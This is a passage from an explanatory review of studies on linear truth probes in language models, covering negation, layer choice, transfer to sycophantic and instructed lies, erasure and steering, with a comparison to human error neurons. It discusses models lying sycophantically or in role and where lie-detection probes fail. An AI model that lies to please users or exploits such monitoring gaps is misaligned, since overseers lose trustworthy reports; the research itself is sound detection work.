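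With equal noise in all directions, a cosine of −0.415 would have lowered the AUROC only to about 0.19. The stronger inversion suggests that the noise is uneven or that the true cosine is more negative than the estimate. Random error in the estimated directions biases the estimated cosine toward zero.

The same study shows why labels matter. Vicidomini took the difference between the true and false members of each pair, across a mix of plain and negated pairs, and looked for the direction along which these differences were largest. Swapping "true" and "false" within any pair doesn't change the result, so the $s$ parts don't cancel. In the simple model, the method finds whichever of $g$ and $s$ is longer. The direction Vicidomini found had a cosine of 0.959 to $s$ and 0.157 to $g$. A difference of means on the same pairs would have used the labels and found $g$.

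### The balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues analyzed a single layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeated the comparison at every layer, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on last-token activations from 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onward. Its AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers it ranked them correctly.

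The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, about 38% lay along the direction that flips and 10% along the general one. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction had the larger share. Bürger and colleagues had analyzed layer 12, so the two directions of similar strength they described may reflect a transition inside the model.

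If these shares are in the same ratio as $|s|^2$ and $|g|^2$, the cosine between the coding directions is about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. When the classes are 6 noise units apart on plain statements, a cosine of −0.6 gives an AUROC below 0.01 on negated ones. The measured variation is therefore consistent with the failed transfer.

The depth of the transition differs between models. The general direction already dominates halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, but the part that flips under negation is still longer halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes ranked negated statements badly even in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, though their model was older and their probes were nonlinear and read the activation over the last word instead of the full stop.

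They report that choosing between the last word and the full stop made little difference to their probes. It made a large difference in Vicidomini's models, where the directions found at the two positions had a cosine of only 0.474. The true and false sentences in a pair end in different words, so a probe at the last word can partly separate them by the word itself. The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so any difference there must have come from earlier in the sentence.

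Truth detection can also get worse in later layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC of a single direction, refitted at each layer, fell from 0.691 at its best layer to 0.551 three layers later. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. When Vicidomini removed the feedforward contributions of those three layers, the AUROC rose to 0.744 instead. The same intervention improved AUROC in all nine models tested. Feedforward parts seem to overwrite the truth signal as the model shifts toward predicting the next token.

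### Truth that has to be computed

Negation adds one simple operation to a fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses nine tasks that need progressively more operations.

| Task | Example (some shortened) | Probe trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfect from layer 4 |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfect by the middle layers |
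| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfect by the middle layers |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfect by the middle layers |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Works only in later layers, AUROC about 0.8 |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Works only in later layers, classes overlap heavily |
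| One arithmetic step | 37 + 15 = 52 | Works well, but only in later layers |
| Two steps | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Classes overlap |
| Three steps | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Classes overlap even more |

At layer 25, the probe trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts and counts over two cities, but much less well to counts over three or more. A model can check a count over two cities by looking up each city in turn, as it would for a pair of facts. Accuracy dropped at three cities and changed little further at four or five. The researchers conclude that counting itself causes the difficulty.

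Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. The probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, although the two tasks are worded almost identically. A probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. In units of noise, the first probe separated true from false statements by 0.25 out of an available 1.3, so the two tasks share little of their truth code.

Probes fail on arithmetic for a partly different reason. A probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones, but the truth signal in the three-step task was itself weak. That task's own truth direction at layer 25 accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in the activations, compared with 17% for single facts.

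The weak signals may come from the model's limited ability as much as from its geometry. The study did not check whether the models could solve these tasks. If an 8-billion-parameter model miscounts five cities a fifth of the time, its activations cannot reliably separate true counts from false ones. The researchers argue that the model can do the five-city task because a probe can read the answer from its activations, but partial ability would also produce an AUROC of 0.82. A direct test would be to ask the model each question and score the probe only on those the model answers correctly. Harder statements were also longer, and the study read only the last token, so the answer might have been available at an earlier token.

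### Asking the model to judge

In most of this work, the model only reads a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction with this prompt was almost at right angles to the direction without it. Probes trained without the prompt lost accuracy when it was present. The loss was sharp at some layers for plain and negated facts, and consistently large for the counting tasks. Different wordings of the prompt gave closely aligned directions.

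However, the prompt improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without the prompt and 1.0 with it. For two-step equations, transfer was weak without the prompt and reached 0.96 with it. Transfer stayed poor for the longer counts even with the prompt. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

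Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little.
- With the question but without "Answer", the truth directions were close to those for the bare statement.
- With "Answer:" but a meaningless opening ("Green table running bright"), the direction changed somewhat less, and transfer looked much as it did for the bare statement.

The improvement thus needs both the question and the cue to answer it, plausibly because the last token then carries the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, which has the same form for arithmetic and geography. This would be a problem for a lie detector, because a probe that reads the prepared answer tracks what the model will say rather than what it believes, and these differ when the model lies. The study contains no lies, so its results can't show which of the two the probe tracks.

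Other kinds of context also move the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle ones. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Developers should therefore test a detector's layer and training prompts in the format in which it will be used.

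### Knowledge, mixed topics and the number of dimensions

Vicidomini also asked how much of the truth signal a single direction captures, and whether this depends on what the model knows. For each set of statement pairs, the study compared a logistic regression probe with the direction along which the true and false members differ most. The last column below gives the direction's separation divided by the probe's, with both separations calculated from AUROCs.

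| Statements (Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 16) | AUROC of main direction | AUROC of logistic regression | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 67% |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 77% |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA together | 0.638 | 0.841 | 35% |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements correctly. Vicidomini notes that the gap in AUROC is slightly wider on CounterFact than on common facts (0.062 against 0.051), and concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the two gaps is smaller than the sampling error of a single AUROC from 250 pairs (about 0.022), and because the main direction keeps more of the signal on the obscure CounterFact facts than on common ones when the signal is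 measured by separation.

Results from 14 models with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters are inconclusive. The paper reports that the gap shrinks within each family as models know more, and this holds for the two Llama models. In the Granite family, however, the model that knew more had a slightly larger gap (0.150 against 0.144). The instruction-tuned Gemma model knew slightly less than the base model but had a smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098).

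Logistic regression also scores each statement along a single direction, so the gap shows how far the direction of largest difference is from the one that best separates the classes. It does not show how many dimensions truth occupies, because a signal can vary along several directions and still be readable with one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studied correctness in nine models, found that the useful signal occupied 3 to 8 dimensions and that nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones.

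How much a model knows affects how strong the signal is. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 of 33 categories of fact had a truth direction with an AUROC above 0.6, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2B. Mixing datasets also makes a single main direction much worse, as the last row of the table shows. One would expect this if different kinds of statement have different task-specific parts, even when none contains a negation.

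### Choosing the layer by transfer

A probe's score on its own task depends on $|g|^2+|s|^2$, and its transfer depends on $|g|^2-|s|^2$. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B where a probe was almost perfect on plain statements, the sum was always large enough for that accuracy, while the difference went from negative to positive. Own-task accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the probe at a given layer ranks negated statements correctly or in reverse. For example, Vicidomini chose layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B by its score on plain statements, and the direction found there ranked negated statements in reverse.

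A common alternative is to pick the layer with the highest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. This ratio has the same weakness when it is computed on a single task. It also peaked at different layers for different tasks in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

Training on both forms removes the inversion at any layer where $g$ is large enough to read, but good scores on both forms then no longer reveal how large $s$ is. It is safer to choose the layer first, using probes that have seen only some of the conditions:

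1. At every layer, train a probe on one condition, such as plain city statements.
2. Score it on the conditions it has not seen, such as negated cities, plain translations and negated translations. Keep the sign, so that an AUROC of 0.05 counts as a failure.
3. Repeat with the other conditions as training data, and choose the layer with the best worst-case score.
4. Train the final probe at that layer on all these conditions, in equal numbers.
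5. Test it on a task that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step is needed because the best of many layers scores well partly by chance. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within 45 pairs and then picked the best layer, the average AUROC was 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664.

The conditions used to choose the layer should be as varied as the statements the detector will face. Layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B would pass a test based on negation and pairs of facts, but a probe trained there on single facts fails when the model has to count five cities.

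## Transfer between kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth, such as truth by definition, works on another, such as truth within a work of fiction. These kinds differ in what "true" means, whereas negation, counting and arithmetic change only how much work it takes to check a statement. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains some truth directions that work for all kinds of truth, some that work for only one, and others at every level in between.

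### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong", about a wrong action | "This is not wrong", about a wrong action |

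Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, each with about 600 true and 600 false statements, and the researchers removed poor statements by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection, each followed by a verdict.

Gemini made the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not". "Not" is therefore probably more common among the false statements in all four generated sets, and a probe could score slightly higher on each set by detecting it. In the ethical set, whether "This is not wrong" is true depends on the action, so transfer to and from that set is better evidence.

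To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked a model multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. They then asked again, posing as an invented expert who stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. For the honest counterpart, the same expert asked the same question but preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell the lies from the honest replies by detecting agreement.

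Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy rate was 8.5%, and it was sycophantic more often when it had been less confident. A professor's opinion is reasonable evidence, so some of these answers may reflect a changed belief rather than a lie. Keeping only questions on which the model had been confident, or had been right, made little difference to transfer, so changed beliefs are probably not the main explanation for the results.

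However, in this dataset the user disagrees with the model's original answer whenever the model lies and agrees with it whenever the model is honest. A probe could learn to detect this disagreement, which exists before the model replies, instead of lying. Cases where the user disagrees and the model keeps its answer would distinguish lying from disagreement, and they must be common, since the sycophancy rate is only 8.5%.

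The expectation-inverted set has about 600 statements, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. Their ten datasets also include three earlier tests in which models deceive in their own words, about insider trading, about their abilities, or as part of a role.

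### Which probes transferred

The main results come from logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, on activations averaged over the tokens of each reply.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | New examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
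| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single-dataset probe |

Probes transferred well between all five kinds of truth, but to only some of the three deception tests. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern.

Transfer among the five kinds is the best evidence in the study for a shared code. If a probe trained on definitions also works on facts about chromosomes, it must detect something present in both. The researchers chose the layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among these five sets, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic, but picking the best of a few layers can't raise a score from chance to 0.99. The five sets also consist mostly of short, simple claims, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that transfer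 can break down when the statements become harder, even if the kind of truth stays the same.

The 0.28 needs interpretation because the expectation-inverted set reverses the labels. A probe trained to give true statements a high "lie" score will rank the five ordinary sets backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this effect with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two always sum to 1. In a Gemma model that always lied to rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 for the true bit and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

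The expectation-inverted probe has an AUROC of 0.28 as a lie detector, so by the same arithmetic it scores 0.72 as a detector of true statements. If it had found the direction that the five kinds share, it would have scored about 0.01 for detecting lies and 0.99 for detecting true statements. An AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a separation of −0.8, so the probe follows literal truth weakly. Much of what it learned must be something else, perhaps whether a statement fits the assigned role.

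Transfer in the other direction supports the same conclusion. The ordinary truth probes scored close to chance on the expectation-inverted set, where a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for honesty as the researchers define it should score near 1. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to change how the model encodes truth, in addition to changing which statements count as lies.

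*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer from sycophancy. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. But these probes learned to detect from the last token of the prompt whether the user's stated answer was wrong, which is close to judging whether a statement is false. Ying and colleagues instead trained probes on the reply to detect whether the model had changed its own answer.

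The different labels and token positions seem a more likely explanation than Pandey's. Pandey's explanation is that probes trained on whole activations also learn task-specific variation, while differences of means capture the part the tasks share. But the transfer scores of 0.83 to 0.85 came from logistic regression on whole activations.

Pandey also studied attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention layers. Across 12 models, a median of 67% of the heads that mattered most for sycophancy were also among the most important for false statements. But a linear probe needs a shared direction, which shared heads do not guarantee. In the six models where Pandey compared the heads' contributions to the two tasks, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Agreement with a user's opinions involved many of the same heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular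 to the one for factual errors.

### Comparing probes by their scores

To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, and didn't distinguish pairs that transferred almost perfectly from pairs that barely transferred. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

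where $w_A$ is the probe under test, $w_B$ is a probe trained on the target task, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the target task's activations.

The numerator is the covariance between the scores $w_A\cdot x$ and $w_B\cdot x$ on the target data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the Mahalanobis cosine is their correlation. Two probes can point in very different directions and still produce scores with a correlation near 1 if they differ only in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

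A straight line on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying and colleagues derived why the relation is so close to a line. Let $s$ be the separation that the tested probe achieves on the target task, in units of noise, and $z$ the largest separation that any linear probe could achieve. With balanced classes,

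$$\cos_\Sigma=\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

When $z$ is large, the cosine simplifies to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both quantities are then S-shaped functions of $s$, and plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt\pi\approx0.56$ at the center.

| Separation s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the line |
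|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

With two balanced classes, the simplified formula $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels. If the target task's own probe separates the classes almost without noise, its scores are practically a copy of the labels, so another probe's scores correlate about equally with both.

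This is the situation in the follow-up's data, where $z$ ranged from 88 to 478 for the truth datasets in the main setting. These values probably reflect overfitting, because the researchers calculated $z$ on the same examples they used to find the best direction, and no dataset had as many examples as the activations have dimensions. The near-perfect line therefore comes close to comparing two measures of one probe's success on one task, its AUROC and its correlation with the labels. The line describes transfer accurately but doesn't identify a separate cause.

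The Mahalanobis cosine is also of little use as a forecast, since anyone with the labeled target examples needed to fit $w_B$ can calculate the AUROC directly. The follow-up suggests finding the target direction without labels, for example with Contrast-Consistent Search. But in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, that method mostly learned to detect the word "not", and a forecast based on such a direction would also track negation instead of truth.

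The line also depends on how common lies are. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92 whatever the proportion of lies, but the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.71 when half the replies are lies and 0.27 when 2% are. A cosine from a balanced test set therefore can't be compared with one from realistic data.

### Base models and chat models

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested them on sycophantic lies in both versions of several models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Separation therefore fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.3. They suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain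 why chat models are more sycophantic.

The size of the effect depends on how the probes were fitted. In two pairs of Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Jayabahu shows how much refitting can change a probe even when the model stays the same. Under one system prompt, a probe trained under a different prompt and a probe refitted under the current one both classified new ally cases perfectly, but on the same rival cases the first scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. Applying one fixed probe to both the base and chat versions of a model would help show whether the representation had changed.

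A sycophantic lie is a reply that contradicts the model's own original answer. If a base model is given replies from the dataset in which a chat model changed its answer, those replies are not the base model's lies, and they may not contradict anything it believes.

Other evidence suggests that sycophantic behavior can change without much change in the geometry. Pandey trained two models to disagree with mistaken users, which reduced sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but the AUROC of sycophancy probes on false statements moved by at most 0.026. Pandey used different models and a different definition of sycophancy, so these results don't contradict the comparison of base and chat models. They make it less likely, though, that the position of the sycophancy code determines how often a model gives in.

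### What the pooled probe establishes

Probes trained on a single dataset failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this to confirm that general truth directions exist.

They define truth directions only by what can be read from them, so by their definition a direction that classifies all the datasets correctly is general across those datasets. They are also right that poor transfer between two single-dataset probes doesn't rule out such a direction. Bürger and colleagues had already shown this for plain and negated statements.

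To work on a new task, a detector needs a part of the code that the new task shares. A probe's success on pooled tasks doesn't show that it has found such a part, because a sum of unrelated codes works on every task that contributes to it. Suppose the model has three codes at right angles: one for the five kinds of truth and the three deception tests, one for sycophantic lies, and one for expectation-inverted lies. If each code gives its own probe an AUROC of 0.999, a probe along their sum scores 0.97 on all three groups. In this example, pooling ten datasets is no harder than pooling three, because eight of the ten share a code.

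A single probe can also work on two tasks when a probe trained on one tends to rank the other's examples in reverse. If the two tasks' codes have a cosine of −0.18 and each gives an AUROC of 0.999 on its own task, a probe trained on one task scores 0.28 on the other, but a probe along the sum of the codes scores 0.98 on both.

The pooled result shows that the probe can't be detecting literal truth alone, because it has to rank true statements as more honest in the five ordinary sets and as less honest in the expectation-inverted one. The high pooled score could arise because the model represents whether a statement is honest under the current instructions, or because the instructions change how the model encodes truth enough for one probe to fit both versions.

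Jayabahu draws a more limited conclusion from a similar result, that the true bit was still linearly readable. Adding labeled rival cases to the training data raised the probe's AUROC for that bit from 0.006 to 1.000, but Jayabahu points out that the pooled probe had about twice as many examples and had seen the deceptive context. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may just have read a copy of it.

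The decisive test would train a probe on nine datasets and score it on the tenth, repeating this for each dataset. In the closest result from Ying and colleagues' comparison, a probe trained on four kinds of truth reached a weak AUROC of 0.62 on sycophantic lies in the chat version of Llama-70B. According to a caption in their appendix, the combined probe approaches the best single-dataset performance on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The appendix lists the five kinds of truth and the two special kinds of lie as training sets, so the out-of-distribution data may be the three deception tests. Success on those tests would be evidence of transfer, but some single-dataset probes already transferred to them. It also wouldn't show that the combined probe could have detected sycophantic lies without training on any.

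Earlier work provides better evidence that pooling can help with new tasks. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) looked for a single boundary between true and false that generalizes across datasets, because probes trained on one or a few datasets may learn incidental features of those datasets. Ying and colleagues report that single-dataset probes in that study lost about 25% accuracy on other data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer across tasks. A shared part would produce this result, but the result doesn't show that the shared part extends to lies told to please a user.

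### Removing the general directions

Ying and colleagues used two erasure methods to look for general and specific directions separately. One adapts iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, deletes its direction from all activations and then trains another:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and record its direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation, so that no later probe can use it.
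3. Repeat until there are five general directions, all at right angles to one another.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove what only some of them share.
5. Train new probes on one dataset at a time, using what remains.

(The main text lists 14 directions removed before the last step, while captions in the appendix give 21 and 22.)

The first general direction classified every dataset well, with accuracies from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later general directions also worked across datasets. After these directions were removed, probes trained on single datasets still did well on their own data but were mostly near chance on the others.

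Five working directions can all come from a single truth feature. In Marks and Tegmark's two-dimensional example, truth moves the activations horizontally, but logistic regression returns the direction $(1,-1)$. Deleting that direction leaves the diagonal $(1,1)$, along which true statements still average higher than false ones. The next probe therefore finds a second "truth direction" at right angles to the first, although only one feature changes with truth. Deleting the horizontal direction, which is the difference between the class means, would have left nothing for a linear probe to find.

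The additional directions count against the simplest account based on unrelated codes. If ten equally strong codes lay at right angles and the noise were equal in every direction, deleting their sum would leave ten codes that add up to zero, so no further direction could rank all ten tasks correctly. But real noise is uneven, and each unrelated code could leave a usable remainder, as the single code does in the two-dimensional example.

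The specific directions show that each dataset contains information about its labels that the general probes did not use. It is less surprising that these directions transfer poorly, since the procedure had already removed most of what transfers. It is also unclear whether they encode truth. If Gemini worded its false fictional statements differently from its other false statements, that difference would also produce a direction that works only for fiction.

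### Erasing one kind of truth

The other method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one of the five kinds of truth at a time, then retrained a probe on each dataset and measured transfer again.

Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, as intended, while probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on their own data. The five kinds therefore can't all use exactly the same direction, but a small difference in direction would be enough to produce this result. Suppose two coding directions have a cosine of 0.9 and each has a separation of 8. Erasing one removes 56% of the other's length and reduces its separation to 3.5, but the AUROC is still 0.99.

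After the researchers erased one kind of truth, a probe might still transfer to some of the remaining kinds but not others, depending on which kind they had erased. They conclude that some directions work for several kinds of truth but not all.

Some transfer would survive erasure even without such directions. Suppose every task has the same shared part $g$, of length 2, and its own part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles. Erasing one task's coding direction removes only 80% of $g$ from the other codes, because that direction also includes the task's own part. It also subtracts 80% of the erased task's own part from every other code, which gives those codes a new overlap. The cosine between any two other tasks falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and their AUROC on each other's data from 0.99 to 0.80. In this example all remaining pairs transfer equally well, so the better evidence for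 partly shared directions is that some real pairs still transferred while others failed.

To estimate how widely the directions are shared, the researchers fitted a model in which any group of datasets can have its own subspace. The model explains each transfer score by the subspaces the two datasets share, with a penalty on the total number of dimensions. It gave the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six datasets. The researchers added the bars in their chart for a fully general direction and for purely specific ones by hand, for comparison.

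A dimension carries the same penalty whether it applies to one dataset or six, so the fit will tend to have few subspaces that apply to only one dataset. It should also tend to include a subspace shared by all datasets if that explained the scores well. It instead produced subspaces shared by smaller groups of datasets, which is evidence against one dominant truth code. A pooled probe could then cover every dataset by combining directions that each work for only some of them. The model also requires all contributions to be positive, so it can't represent a reversed code like the one behind the 0.28.

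### Steering with general and specific directions

A direction can be readable without influencing what the model says. To test for influence, Ying and colleagues added directions from their first erasure method to layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much more likely the model was to give the correct answer than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

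On average, the directions specific to one dataset raised the difference in log-probability between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, respectively. Where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Where it initially preferred the wrong answer, there was almost no effect. The specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

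The comparison favors the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and the test was also factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which had sycophantic lies in its training data. The general direction would behave this way if it were a sum of separate codes, because it would include the harmful sycophancy part as well as the helpful factual ones. But a shared direction could also fail to steer the model if the model doesn't use it when choosing an answer.

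Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for steering. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a pooled probe to work on a kind of lie missing from its training data. They recommend training detectors on data as diverse as possible, and warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

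## Error signals across tasks in people and in language models

People often notice a slip, such as pressing the wrong key, before anything on the screen shows it. Recordings of single neurons in the human brain show part of how this works. They also provide evidence on whether one error signal can serve several tasks and still carry the details of each, a question that results from a pooled probe don't settle.

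### Two tasks that cause different slips

Zhongzheng Fu and six colleagues recorded neurons in 34 patients for *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022). Doctors had placed thin electrodes in the patients' brains to plan possible epilepsy surgery. The electrodes reached two areas on the inner side of the frontal lobe, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, which earlier work had linked to error monitoring.

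*To err is human*, Caltech's account of the study, describes the two tasks. In the Stroop task, participants see a color word in colored letters, such as "blue" in green letters, and press the button for the color of the letters. Reading is such a strong habit that they sometimes press the button for the word instead. In the other task, participants see three digits and press the button for the one that differs from the other two. For 311 the answer is 3, but people are drawn to press 1 because the 3 is in first position and the other digits are both 1.

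Errors come from a reading habit in one task and from spatial distraction in the other, but the pattern of neural activity after an error looked very similar in both. The same neurons also carried information specific to each task, which a person needs in order to correct the mistake.

*Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) reviews recordings from people and macaques in which error neurons change their firing most about 100 milliseconds after the wrong action. This happens before any feedback arrives, so the signal is not a reaction to being told about the mistake. Most of the human error neurons respond to errors in both tasks, and the responses of the rest depend on the task.

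### One population, two readouts

Caltech compares the neural activity to a cake that gives different slices when cut in different directions. In an imaginary example with three neurons, neuron A fires after any error, B only after Stroop errors, and C only after errors in the digit task.

| Event | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response in either task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
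| Stroop error | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Digit-task error | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A readout with weights (1, ½, ½) gives 3 for either kind of error and 0 for a correct response, so it detects errors but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. A readout with weights (0, 1, −1) gives +2 for Stroop errors, −2 for digit-task errors and 0 for correct responses. The two readouts are at right angles, and different parts of the brain could use them at the same time.

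A difference-of-means decoder trained only on Stroop would have the weights (1, 1, 0). It would give a Stroop error a score of 4 and a digit-task error a score of 2, ranking both above correct responses. But its threshold would also be 2, halfway between the scores for correct Stroop responses (0) and Stroop errors (4), so in noisy data it would miss half of the digit-task errors.

The evidence for general monitoring signals in the brain is weaker for conflict, which is the effort of overriding a habit and also occurs on trials that people get right. Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, discusses a study that recorded electrical activity inside the skull during three tasks. Decoders could detect conflict within each task but did not generalize across tasks. These recordings combine the activity of many neurons, so they may obscure a code that single neurons would reveal. In the single-neuron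 data, some cells responded to one kind of conflict wherever it occurred. Badre concludes that the signals are only partly general, because they track a particular source of conflict across tasks. This resembles the truth directions that work for some kinds of truth but not all.

### Slips and false beliefs

In a review, Fu and colleagues propose that the brain detects an error by comparing the action that fits the current goal with a copy of the command sent to the muscles. Some neurons would fire when the two differ. An error would then be an exclusive-or of the two, just as a lie is a mismatch between belief and reply. The proposal rests largely on recordings from macaques and still needs testing in people.

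If this account is right, the signal depends on the person having the correct answer available. In both tasks it always was, because the screen showed everything needed to answer. Someone who misunderstood the Stroop instructions and meant to name the word would press "blue" without any mismatch, so the proposed circuit would produce no error signal.

A typing experiment that the review describes fits this account. Software secretly corrected some of the typists' errors and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. The typists accepted responsibility for both the corrections and the inserted errors, but they slowed down only after errors they had made themselves, whether or not those errors appeared on the screen.

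The recordings cover only two tasks, which are fairly similar. Both require fast button presses, and in both the person knows the rule. Fu and colleagues predict that in an unfamiliar task the general signal would be present immediately, while task-specific signals would develop with practice. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, so the recordings show that these two tasks share a code, but not whether a third would share it.

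### Probes for a model's own mistakes

A language model can also make mistakes on problems it can solve, but many of its wrong answers occur because it never learned the relevant facts or learned them wrongly. Tests of correctness probes usually mix these kinds of error.

Azizian and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answer seven sets of questions. Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge. TriviaQA and SQuAD also test general knowledge but supply a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic, and GSM8K longer mathematical word problems. Another language model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For each set, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict this label from the last layer's activation at the token that ends the answer. Using an earlier layer or the preceding token gave similar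 results.

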